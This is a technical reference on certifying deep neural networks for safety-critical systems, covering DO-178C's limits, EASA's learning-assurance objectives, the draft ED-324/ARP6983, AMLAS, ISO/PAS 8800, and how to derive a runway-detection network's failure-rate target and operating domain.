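# Reference methods for developing and verifying deep neural networks in safety-critical use

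## Why conventional software assurance does not fit a trained network

A deep neural network is a computer program that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers to turn an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as "runway" or "no runway". A training procedure sets these numbers from examples, so engineers do not choose them. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices want to use such networks for tasks that nobody has managed to program well by hand. Some of these tasks are safety-critical, meaning that an error can injure or kill people. Standards for safety-critical software have existed for decades, and they assume that people wrote the program. Companies usually have to convince a regulator or an independent assessor that they have met these standards.

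### What a deep neural network is

A neural network is built from small calculations called neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with two inputs might have weights 0.8 and −0.5 and bias 0.1. For inputs 1 and 0.4, the sum is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the output is 0.7. For inputs 0.2 and 1, the sum is 0.16 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.24, so the output is 0.

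Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A "deep" network has several layers between input and output. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a network that sorts images into faces and cars. The first layers detect edges and colours, and the last ones assemble noses, eyes and wheels. Modern networks can have hundreds of millions of weights, according to *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018).

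In supervised learning, the most common kind of training, developers collect examples with the right answers attached and choose a loss function, a formula for how wrong an output is. Suppose the right answer for the inputs 1 and 0.4 is 1. The neuron above gave 0.7, so the squared-error loss is 0.09. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and the bias. Subtracting one tenth of each slope from the corresponding value changes the weights to 0.86 and −0.476 and the bias to 0.16. The output rises to about 0.83 and the loss falls to about 0.03. Training repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over many examples, adjusting all the weights at once. Developers usually then freeze the weights, so the network does not change in operation.

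Safety depends on generalisation, which is how well the frozen network performs on inputs from its operating domain that it was not trained on. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) treats generalisation as the central challenge of verifying a model. The paper also warns that the word "validation" can cause confusion, because machine-learning developers use it for the frequent checks that steer training, while software engineers use it for an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs.

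### How conventional standards build confidence

The main software standard in civil aviation is DO-178C. RTCA, a US standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed it in 2011, and its first version dates from 1982. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, recounts this history. DO-178C sets objectives and leaves the choice of technique largely to the developer. How many objectives apply depends on the assurance level, which follows from the worst effect a software failure could have.

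A high-level requirement might be that the software shall warn the crew if the aircraft seems about to land with its landing gear retracted. Engineers refine this into a low-level requirement that a programmer can implement without further information, such as to warn the crew if the gear is up and either the height is below 500 feet or the throttle is closed. The programmer writes the code and puts the requirement's number in a comment above it, which serves as a trace. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, explain that code that can't be traced to any requirement may be a function nobody asked for, and that if a requirement has no code, somebody probably forgot to implement it.

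Tests come from the requirements too, and structural coverage measures how much of the code they exercise. One test in which the warning sounds executes every statement. A second, with the gear down and no warning, makes the decision false. Suppose the programmer wrote "throttle open" instead of "throttle closed". If the height is below 500 feet in both tests, the mistake changes neither result. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter because the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome on its own. This requires two more tests, both above 500 feet with the gear up, one with the throttle open and one with it closed. The faulty code fails both.

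The table sets out the levels; its last column follows Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, a vendor's summary.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None, but tests must cover all requirements |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

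ISO 26262, the standard for cars, works in much the same way. Its levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, and depend on judgements of how often people will be in the hazardous situation, how well the driver can control it, and how severe the outcome could be. Its part on software calls for code inspection and structural coverage.

Holloway and Graydon set out to make explicit the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. They observed that this argument depends on two things from outside the standard, the system requirements and a separate safety process. DO-178C can support the claim that the code does what the requirements specify and nothing else, but whether those requirements are the right ones must be decided outside the standard.

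### Where the argument fails

Aravantinos and Diehl use the example of a requirement that a function "shall recognize obstacles in urban context". This is acceptable as a high-level requirement, but the more detailed requirements that should follow from it are missing, because nobody can define in terms of pixels what makes part of an image an obstacle. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that if engineers could break the function into smaller, fully specified functions, they could program those directly and would not need a network. The gap therefore comes more from the tasks that people give to networks than from the networks themselves.

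They propose replacing low-level requirements with everything the training software needs to produce the network: the training data, the architecture and the settings of the training run. This keeps the chain of documents intact and usefully records which version of a dataset produced which weights. But a reviewer cannot read a hundred thousand labelled images and judge whether they are right, as they can with the sentence about the landing gear. If the images include no pedestrians in wheelchairs, nothing in the dataset shows that a requirement is missing.

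The problem is smaller where a network replaces an existing algorithm. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a function from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, in which a compact network replaces a heavier conventional computation. The old algorithm could presumably serve as the network's specification, whereas a camera function has no earlier algorithm to use in this way.

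Even a complete specification would not explain the weights. In the example above, one weight went from 0.8 to 0.86 because of a training example and the size of a step, and no requirement mentions either. In a real network, thousands or millions of examples have influenced the same weight. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) consider it practically impossible to map weights to specific functions, and conclude that developers cannot achieve the traceability objectives of DO-178C for such a model. DO-178C does let developers keep configuration tables apart from the code, as parameter data, and a file of weights resembles such a table. Developers who treated the weights this way would have to verify all the behaviour that results from them, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider practical for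 small, simple tables but impossible for a large network.

Structural coverage has the opposite problem of being far too easy to achieve. A network mostly repeats the same multiply-and-add loops, whatever the input. Pei and colleagues measured coverage on fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets, including handwritten digits, road scenes and malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of code for every network, and a single input was enough for most of them.

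Stricter coverage criteria do not solve the problem. A ReLU contains a decision about whether a sum is positive, but one image sends thousands of sums through the same line of code, so a single run will normally produce both outcomes. If each neuron is treated as a separate decision instead, full MC/DC coverage becomes either trivial or intractable, according to *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018). It is trivial with tanh, a smooth activation function that has no branches, and intractable with ReLU. Just 300 ReLU neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Researchers have also proposed counting activated neurons instead of lines of code, but this has its own problems. MC/DC does carry over directly to another kind of machine-learning model, the decision tree, because its logic is in its branches, as *Using Machine Learning Safely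 in Automotive Software* (2018) points out.

A coverage figure of 100% for a network is true but almost worthless as evidence about unintended behaviour, which coverage analysis exists to find. This is arguably worse than an objective that developers cannot meet, because everyone can at least see when a trace is missing.

Test results also mean something different for a network. If the landing-gear code fails a test, it has a bug that someone fixes, but nobody can expect a network to pass all its tests. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) give the example of a requirement to recognise an object with 98% probability. Someone must then show that the other 2% does not endanger the aircraft, and that the figure will hold for images outside the test set. Luettig and colleagues describe predicting performance on unseen data as an open research problem. Aviation does accept statistical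 evidence elsewhere. They report that one route to approval for low-visibility landings requires at least 46 successful approaches, spread over a range of weights, winds and ground equipment. Engineers know fairly well what makes one approach differ from another and can plan those flights accordingly, but they have no comparable list of what makes street scenes differ.

Carmakers have had the same problem. Borg and colleagues held a series of workshops with automotive experts in Sweden and concluded that ISO 26262, then in its first edition, "largely contravenes the nature of" deep neural networks.

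Much of DO-178C still applies to a trained network. Dmitriev and colleagues reviewed each objective in the standard and found that planning, configuration management and quality assurance work for a network at any level. They argue that developers can meet every applicable objective at Level D, assuming mainly that the weights stay fixed in operation and that training takes place before the software process begins, so that the software team receives a finished network as a design to implement. This result is useful for low-criticality functions, but it depends on Level D having no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage. Those objectives apply from Level C upwards and are hard to meet for a network.

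### The industry's own gap analysis

The aviation industry reached a similar conclusion. SAE International, which publishes engineering standards, and EUROCAE formed a joint working group on artificial intelligence. Before drafting new standards, the group had to establish why the existing ones were inadequate. The two organizations published its answer, the Statement of Concerns, in spring 2021, SAE International as AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and EUROCAE as ER-022, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021).

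Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, summarise the concerns about applying conventional assurance to a trained network. Current standards for systems, software and hardware were not designed for specifications made of data. Gaps in the training data can lead to unintended behaviour, which conventional verification is poor at finding. Designers and users may be unable to explain an output. The network's outputs also carry a statistical uncertainty that the conventional, deterministic systems around it have to allow for. They conclude that traditional assurance methods are not enough on their own.

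Both the FAA and EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, have endorsed these concerns, which are about as close to agreed as anything in this field. The document offers less help in addressing them. Dmitriev and colleagues note that it discusses possible approaches without going into the objectives of particular standards. It goes only as far as the next steps towards a new standard, which the same working group went on to draft as ED-324/ARP6983.

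### What would count as a reference method

Researchers have proposed plenty of methods to fill the gap. An engineer who has to sign for an aircraft needs to know which of them will convince people who did not invent them. A method that does so is a *reference method*, and the yardstick for it is this reference's own, not a definition from any standard. It consists of five tests:

1. Another team can repeat the method from its written procedure.
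2. The procedure states the conditions under which its result holds.
3. The pass criterion follows from the safety requirement.
4. Different laboratories get the same result.
5. A standard or an authority accepts the method.

A reference method for neural networks most closely resembles the reference measurement procedure of metrology, the science of measurement. Laboratories accept such a procedure as good enough for calibration or for checking other procedures that measure the same quantity. They trust a routine cholesterol test, for instance, because it agrees with one. Repeatability, stated conditions and agreement between laboratories matter in both cases. But a metrological procedure gives a value with an uncertainty and has no pass mark, whereas a safety engineer needs a verdict. It also assumes a well-defined quantity, such as the cholesterol in a blood sample, which is the same whoever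 measures it. A network's failure rate depends on the inputs it meets, so two laboratories that describe the operating domain differently can get different figures and both be right. Agreement between laboratories is therefore likely to be harder to reach for networks than for blood samples.

Structural coverage is a good first case for applying the five tests. For the landing-gear code, MC/DC does well on all five, and its only weakness is that DO-178C assumes a program's logic is in its branches. For a network, line coverage still has a written procedure, any laboratory would get the same 100%, and regulators accept the measure. But it fails on its conditions of validity, because the network's logic is in its weights. It also fails on its pass criterion, because a single random image can produce full coverage without showing whether the network can find the runway.

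## Choosing a development process

A team that trains a network needs a process to follow, as software teams have in DO-178C, and several organisations have tried to write one. EASA's concept papers and the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 are for aviation, ISO/PAS 8800 is for cars, and AMLAS and ISO/IEC TR 5469 are for any industry. The choice therefore depends largely on the developer's industry, but none of these frameworks is yet the equivalent of DO-178C for neural networks.

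### EASA's W-shaped cycle

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm goes down from requirements through design to code, and the right arm goes up through testing to a final check of the requirements. In 2020 EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing vision systems for aircraft, adapted the V to machine learning by adding a second one. Their *CoDANN II* (2021) reproduces the resulting W. The first V leads to a trained network that has passed its tests, and the second leads to the model deployed on the target hardware.

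EASA's *Concept Paper*, in its Issue 02, attaches numbered objectives to each step. Suppose a company wants to build a camera system that finds the runway and helps the pilot of a small aircraft to line up with it. Its team would go through the W roughly as follows:

1. The team writes the requirements for the machine-learning constituent, including those for its data, and defines its operating domain, for instance as ranges of altitude, distance and weather (DA-02 to DA-07).
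2. It collects, labels and cleans images, splits them into training, validation and test sets, and verifies them against the data requirements (DM-01 to DM-07).
3. Before training, it fixes the architecture, the loss function and the acceptable levels of performance and robustness (LM-01, LM-02). It qualifies the training tools to the extent that it wants to rely on them (LM-03), and provides a bound on how much worse the network could do on unseen images (LM-04).
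4. It trains the network and documents the result (LM-05). If it then prunes the network by removing weights, or quantises it by storing numbers less precisely, it assesses the effect (LM-06).
5. It measures performance on the test set (LM-09), and checks that the output stays stable under disturbances such as sensor noise (LM-12) and robust in adverse conditions such as fog (LM-13). It also checks the bound from step 3 (LM-14).
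6. It converts the network for the aircraft's computer, validates every transformation (IMP-04), and develops the resulting software and hardware under existing standards (IMP-05).
7. It repeats the performance, stability and robustness checks on the deployed model (IMP-08 to IMP-10).
8. It confirms that the data and all this verification were adequate (DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12), and verifies the original requirements as for any other system (DA-10).

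These numbers are from Issue 02. EASA is also basing its rulemaking on that version, according to its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

EASA expects teams to repeat parts of this cycle many times, which can take more work than it does for conventional software. A programmer who fixes the landing-gear code can rerun the failed test. But if the runway network fails in step 5 and the team adds images or changes the training settings, the test set may no longer be valid, because the team has used it to steer development. The team may then have to collect a new, independent one. Similarly, DM-08 comes late in the cycle because tests on the target hardware might show that the network performs poorly on wet runways, and the team would then have to reconsider both the operating domain and the data.

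The applicable objectives depend partly on the assurance level and how much authority the system has. At EASA's AI Level 1, the system assists and the human decides and acts, as when the pilot flies the approach using the camera's guidance. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions itself while the human oversees it. The AI level is separate from the assurance level, so a system that only gives advice can still be safety-critical.

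EASA also limits what it will accept at first. No part of the constituent may be at assurance level A or B, and the developer may not lower the level of any part by pointing to protection elsewhere in the system. EASA excludes networks that keep learning in operation. It limits unsupervised learning, which works without labelled answers, to Level D, partly because its generalisation bounds are harder to provide. A developer who can't fully meet the learning-assurance objectives may add a protective layer, such as a monitor that hands over to a conventional backup. EASA does not accept such a layer as compensation for gaps in the safety assessment.

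### How much an objective settles

LM-04 looks like the most rigorous of these objectives, since it calls for a number with mathematics behind it. EASA gives an example from statistical learning theory, where the gap between the error rate in training and the error rate in operation stays below

√[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N].

N is the number of training images, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a family of models is, and for neural networks it generally grows with the number of weights. For a very small network with d = 10,000, trained on 100,000 images, with δ = 1%, the first term is 10,000 × ln 20, or about 29,960, and the second is only 4.6. Dividing their sum by 100,000 gives 0.30, and the square root is 0.55. If this network is wrong on 2% of its training images, the theory guarantees only that it will be wrong on less than 57%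 of new ones. Reducing the gap from 55 percentage points to one would take about 1.2 billion images, and a camera network would normally be far larger than this one.

EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too loose unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data, and suggests bounds that use a large test set and don't depend on the model's complexity. In the simplest version, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, about 23,000 test images are enough to limit the gap between test error and operational error to one percentage point with 99% confidence. This figure is much more practical, but the images must be independent samples from the operating domain, and successive frames from one approach aren't independent. EASA also gives no figure for how small the gap has to be.

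DM-07, on verifying the data, has the same weakness. To check completeness, EASA suggests, among other methods, dividing the operating domain into boxes and counting the images in each. With ten ranges of altitude, ten of distance, six times of day and five kinds of weather, the runway system has 3,000 boxes. For LM-16, EASA expects the team to evaluate performance over all pairs of parameters, such as each altitude range with each kind of weather. There are 350 such pairs, and 100 well-chosen images can include all of them while leaving 2,900 boxes empty. Issue 02 lets the developer decide how finely to divide the domain and how many images each box should have, and these decisions determine whether the empty boxes are acceptable. The boxes also don't capture things like the scenery around the runway, which EASA considers impossible to list exhaustively.

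EASA tried to fill these gaps by managing MLEAP, a European-funded research project on concrete ways to meet the learning-assurance objectives. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the notice announcing the final report, describes an assessment of methods for representative data, generalisation and robustness, and a generic development pipeline for the W-shaped cycle. However, Issue 02 concludes from the project's earlier results that developers must assess completeness case by case, with several methods and usually a lot of expert judgement.

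### What Proposed Issue 03 changes

EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024 and Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026, according to a paper EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The new text covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge, according to the announcement of the consultation, which ran until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It also covers Level 3 systems, which may operate with the human at a distance or absent.

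*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the opening chapters, reports that the W-shaped cycle remains. It also describes a new "net safety benefit" provision, under which a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one, unless its failure could be catastrophic. A blog post is weak evidence for the details of a regulatory text, and the text may change after the consultation. But if this provision is kept, it could matter more to developers than the added techniques, because some Level B functions might then qualify as Level C.

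The concept papers are not rules, but EASA can apply material from Issue 02 to individual certification projects until the rules exist. EASA published a separate proposal for detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025.

### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

The joint working group of EUROCAE and SAE International, whose members come from companies, authorities and universities, is writing the industry's counterpart. It presented draft 7 at an FAA meeting in August 2025, and the slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), set out the main ideas.

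The central concept is the machine-learning constituent, which groups one or more models with the data processing they need so that they can be assured as a single unit. This grouping is needed because conventional standards divide a system into software items and hardware items, each with its own standard, and a trained network does not fit neatly into either category. For the runway system, the constituent would include the code that crops and rescales each camera image. If that code rescaled images differently in flight than in training, the network could fail even with correct weights, and a review of the weights alone would miss the cause. A constituent can contain several items or be part of one, as when a small network sits inside a larger conventional program. Existing system and safety standards apply unchanged outside the constituent.

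The draft consists mainly of objectives, and how many apply depends on how badly a failure would affect safety. System-level requirements guide performance, data quality and the process. The working group treats safety in machine learning as reaching performance thresholds and accepting some error. It also regards a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These positions are compatible only if somebody has set the thresholds properly, because a network that reaches them counts as correct however many errors they allow.

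The first issue covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. Aircraft developers still have to carry out the usual hazard assessment, and they may use the standard only if the result is Level C or lower, not Level A or B. Dmitriev and colleagues had already argued that a finished network can meet DO-178C's objectives at Level D, so for airborne software the draft adds essentially one level. It also covers the data and the training, which they had placed outside the software process.

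Air traffic management has its own scales, SWAL and AL. The draft standard extends to SWAL 2 and AL 3, but EASA's paper excludes both for now. A supplier could therefore follow the draft within its stated limits and still have an application that EASA will not accept.

### Why it is taking so long

The working group dates from 2019. Its terms of reference allowed six months for the Statement of Concerns, which took until April 2021. A common vocabulary followed in December 2024. The first SAE ballot on the standard ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The working group was still dealing with them on 1 August, when EUROCAE opened a separate consultation that was due to run until mid-September (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). A second SAE ballot was planned for March 2026 and publication for June.

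The standard did not appear in June. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, shows it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. The accompanying report on use cases has slipped further, from the second quarter of 2026 to 30 June 2027, so companies may have the standard for six months before they see official examples of how to apply it.

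The 1,800 comments are weaker evidence of disagreement than they seem, because reviewers of a long standard send many wording corrections as well as objections. Two organisations also have to approve the same text through separate procedures, which would take time even if everyone agreed. The scope of the first issue is stronger evidence of disagreement, since it leaves out levels A and B, reinforcement learning, information security and human factors after more than six years of work. The working group says it limited the levels and learning methods to protect against the uncertainties of a new technology. These limits probably also made agreement easier, since they exclude the cases where a weak method could do the most harm.

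### AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. It has much in common with EASA's cycle, but its end product is a safety case for the machine-learning component. The developer builds the safety case in six stages: scoping the assurance, setting the safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage comes with a template for part of the argument. In the verification stage, for example, the top claim is that the model meets its safety requirements, and the developer supports it with test results or formal proofs. The people who train the model must not have access to the verification data.

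AMLAS is the easiest of these frameworks to adopt because it is free, complete and independent of any industry. But it is guidance from a university, and following it does not by itself satisfy any regulator. A well-structured argument can also rest on poor evidence. A developer can fill in the template with a test on 500 images as easily as with one on 50,000, so a reviewer has to check whether the evidence is good enough.

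ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in production road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. A pedestrian detector that misses someone in dark clothing usually belongs in the second category, since nothing in it has broken. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer derives the AI system's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, manages the datasets through their own life cycle, analyses how the AI's shortcomings could lead to harm, and builds an assurance argument. After sale, the developer continues to detect and correct problems in operation. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must eventually turn into a full standard or withdraw.

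ISO/IEC TR 5469, from January 2024, starts a step earlier, with whether a developer should use AI for the function at all. It sorts applications by how the AI is used, from systems that make safety decisions automatically to those kept so separate that they can't affect safety. It also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing functional-safety standards are enough for Class I. They are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify the required properties and methods for achieving them. Technology is in Class III if engineers can't identify those properties and methods. A camera network that guides an aircraft would be in Class II at best, and an assessor who doubts the available methods could argue for Class III.

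TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. In 2025, ISO and IEC were still drafting a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

| Framework | Scope | What the developer must do | Status | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Aviation; mainly supervised learning; no Level A or B at first | Meet objectives for data, training, verification and deployment | Guidance since March 2024; Proposed Issue 03 published June 2026 | Most techniques and all acceptable levels |
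| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aircraft and air traffic systems; offline supervised learning; Level C or below in aircraft | Define a constituent and meet objectives scaled to the effect of failure | Draft; target 31 December 2026 | Performance thresholds, which come from the system requirements |
| AMLAS | Machine-learning components in any industry | Build a safety case in six stages | University guidance since 2021 | The strength of the evidence for each claim |
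| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in production road vehicles | Derive requirements, manage data, analyse safety, argue the case, monitor in operation | Provisional specification since December 2024 | Metrics and target values |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440 | AI and functional safety in any industry | TR 5469: nothing binding; classify the use and the technology | TR published January 2024; TS in drafting in 2025 | Choice of methods for Class II |

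An aircraft project in Europe should probably plan around Issue 02 and follow the drafts of ED-324. A carmaker would start from ISO/PAS 8800. AMLAS combines well with either, since it organises evidence the developer must produce anyway.

### Evidence without pass marks

All these frameworks specify what evidence the developer must produce, but they seldom specify which technique or result is good enough. DO-178C also leaves many techniques open, so this is not a fault in itself. But MC/DC has an exact definition, and an assessor can check whether the tests achieve it. LM-13 requires the developer to verify robustness in adverse conditions but has no comparable criterion. For fog, the developer must propose how thick it should be, how many foggy images to use and how much performance may drop.

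Some of this freedom is justified. Issue 02 leaves acceptable levels to the developer because they generally depend on the use, and a single robustness figure would make little sense for both a runway detector and a program that recommends cruising altitudes. A badly chosen figure could also give false assurance, as line coverage does. This reasoning does not apply to LM-04, because the classical bounds are useless for large networks in any application.

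Two competent teams could therefore follow the same framework, meet every objective and still hold their networks to very different standards. In practice the developer and the authority have to agree on thresholds for each project, ideally before training starts. LM-02 already requires the developer to state acceptable levels at that point, and meeting a threshold that the team chose after seeing the test results is much weaker evidence.

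## Stating what the network must do and where

A team that chooses a threshold before training has to know what the threshold measures and in which conditions it must hold. The example for this and most later steps is the camera system from the previous section, which finds the runway and helps the pilot of a small aircraft line up with it. The system is hypothetical, and its figures are assumptions except where a source is named.

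### Describing the operating domain

Engineers describe an operating domain mainly by listing parameters and the values each may take. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, set out a way of doing this that they intend as a basis for ED-324/ARP6983. They sort the parameters into environmental ones, such as weather, operational ones, such as altitude, and the health of the system itself. Where it matters, engineers also state how often each value occurs. For the runway system, the result might look like this:

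| Group | Parameter | Range | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Distance to touchdown point | 0.4 to 4 km | None |
| Operational | Height above runway | 50 to 1,100 ft | Descent angles below 2° or above 5° |
| Environmental | Light | Daylight | Low sun straight ahead |
| Environmental | Visibility | At least 5 km | Falling snow |
| Environmental | Runway | Paved, 18 to 45 m wide, with painted markings | Closed or snow-covered runways |
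| System health | Camera | Working, with a clean lens | Any reported fault |

The ranges alone usually allow combinations that fall outside the real domain. For example, an aircraft 1,100 feet up and 400 metres from touchdown would need a 40-degree dive to land. The limits on descent angle leave only about 36% of the combinations of height and distance. Some of the 3,000 boxes in the previous section should be empty, so the team should decide which ones before it looks at the data. Otherwise, it could claim afterwards that any box without data was meant to be empty.

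Kaakai and colleagues call a point an edge case if exactly one parameter is at its limit, and a corner case if two or more are. A corner case is infeasible if it falls outside the function's intended use, as a 40-degree dive does. The network must work correctly on edge cases and feasible corner cases.

The domain of a constituent can also be larger than that of the network inside it. In Kaakai and colleagues' example, a take-off function has to work from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, at speeds up to Mach 0.4. Too little training data is available from below sea level, so the network's domain starts at zero feet and the rest of the constituent has to handle lower altitudes. The Mach 0.4 limit might also be wrong, because heavy cargo aircraft often exceed it during take-off. If the designers meant to include these aircraft, a requirement is missing, and the omission will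 be discovered only in service.

A missing parameter is much harder to notice than a wrong range, which is exposed when an instrument shows a value outside it. Suppose an airport has a newly paved taxiway beside the runway, and the two look alike from the air. Every value in the table is within its range, but the network has never had to tell two such strips apart. Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs novelty data, which are inside the domain as described but would have been excluded by a better description. Checking images against the listed ranges can't reveal them. Engineers have to rely on pilots, incident reports and failed tests to find missing parameters, and I know of no procedure that shows a list to be complete.

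*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) derives the domain more systematically, from a concept of operations (a description of how people will use the system) and a breakdown of the system's functions. Reviewers can then check the reason for each parameter, but any situation missing from the concept of operations will also be missing from the domain.

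Excluding a condition from the domain only helps if the pilot or the system can tell in flight that the condition is present. The system can calculate the sun's position from the time and the aircraft's heading, and the airport reports visibility. But if the domain excluded "worn markings", the pilot would have to notice them from four kilometres away.

### From a hazard to a number

The next step is to decide how often the network may be wrong. For large aircraft, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) links the severity of a failure condition to how often it may occur. A major condition significantly reduces safety margins or significantly increases the crew's workload, and its probability must be on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. The runway requirement follows in four steps:

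1. The hazard is that the system shows a dangerously wrong position and nothing warns the pilot. The example treats this as major, so the limit is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. This corresponds to Level C, the strictest level that EASA and the draft ED-324 currently allow for aircraft.
2. The system matters only during the approach, and the example assumes one approach per flight hour. The limit is therefore 10⁻⁵ per approach. The FAA's own rule for such cases gives the same result, since it takes the probability per flight and divides it by one hour, however long the flight is.
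3. A runtime monitor checks the network's output and blanks the display if something looks wrong. The example assumes that it misses at most one dangerous error in ten.
4. Dividing 10⁻⁵ by one tenth gives 10⁻⁴. The network may give a dangerous wrong position in at most one approach in 10,000.

"Dangerous" also needs a definition. Here it means that the reported position is off to one side by more than half the runway's width for at least one second.

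The result depends on several further assumptions:

- The pilot can see the runway and correct the error. If pilots relied on the system in fog, the condition would probably be hazardous, and the network's limit would fall to 10⁻⁶.
- The figure for large aircraft also suits a small one. This is probably strict.
- Network errors may use up the whole allowance. If camera and computer faults took half of it, the network's limit would be 5 × 10⁻⁵.
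- The one-in-ten figure holds for the errors this network actually makes, which depends on whether the monitor and the network tend to fail together.
- A blank display is only a minor problem. At the limit, the monitor would catch nine dangerous errors in 100,000 approaches, but false alarms would blank the display as well.

The pilot's help is already the reason for classifying the condition as major, so the team cannot count it again by claiming that pilots catch nine errors in ten and relaxing the network's limit to 10⁻³. In any case, the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors.

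A less obvious assumption is that a network's wrong answers have a failure rate. The FAA distinguishes failures, where something stops working as intended, from errors, such as mistakes in requirements or design. For complex systems, developers use assurance levels to set how rigorous development must be to control design errors, and don't normally give those errors a probability. When a network mistakes a taxiway for a runway, no part has broken, and often nobody can identify a specific mistake in the design. The network will still be wrong with some frequency, and it seems most sensible to treat that frequency as a failure rate, but a developer would have to agree this with the authority.

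Even then, the FAA treats the 10⁻⁵ limit as approximate and may accept up to twice that figure as "on the order of" the limit. Meeting the limit is some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough. For many major conditions, the FAA accepts a qualitative assessment or a good service record instead. A new kind of network has no service record, so the number matters more. In cars, ISO 26262 uses a hazard to set an integrity level, which determines the practices developers must follow. The level doesn't give a target rate for a pedestrian detector, so developers have to find one another way.

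### Why accuracy per image is misleading

Developers usually measure a network's accuracy per image, while the requirement above is per approach. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second for 100 seconds, or 1,000 images per approach. If the team finds that the network is dangerously wrong in 0.01% of images and reports that it meets the limit of 10⁻⁴, it has mistaken a rate per image for a rate per approach.

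An approach contains 0.1 wrong images on average, and an error is dangerous only if it lasts for ten images in a row. The rate per approach therefore depends on how the wrong images are grouped:

| Pattern of wrong images | Approaches with a dangerous error | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered independently | About 1 in 10³⁷ | Far below |
| Runs of 10 | About 1 in 100 | 100 times too many |
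| Runs of 100 | About 1 in 1,000 | 10 times too many |
| Whole approaches | 1 in 10,000 | At the limit |

All four networks are 99.99% accurate per image. The case with independent errors is unrealistic because successive images look almost the same, so a network that gets one wrong will usually get the next wrong too. Runs of errors lasting a second or more are much more plausible, and with them the network could miss its target by a factor of 100 even though its test report looks perfect.

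Improving accuracy per image can make the system less safe. A network that gets 1% of images wrong, but only isolated ones, would almost never get ten in a row wrong. If retraining raised its accuracy to 99.99% but the remaining errors came in runs of ten, one approach in 100 would become dangerous. The team should therefore score whole approaches, although showing a rate of 10⁻⁴ directly takes tens of thousands of approaches.

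### The specification problem

The requirement now has a domain, a rate and a definition of "dangerous", but it still does not describe what a runway looks like. Some networks, such as the Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes, don't have this problem because they replace an existing algorithm. If the algorithm is a lookup table, the table gives the expected answer for every input it covers. A computer can then generate millions of test cases with exact answers, and the pass criterion can be a maximum difference from the table. Researchers have trained networks to replace the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. Such a network will reproduce any mistakes in the table, so somebody still has to check the table.

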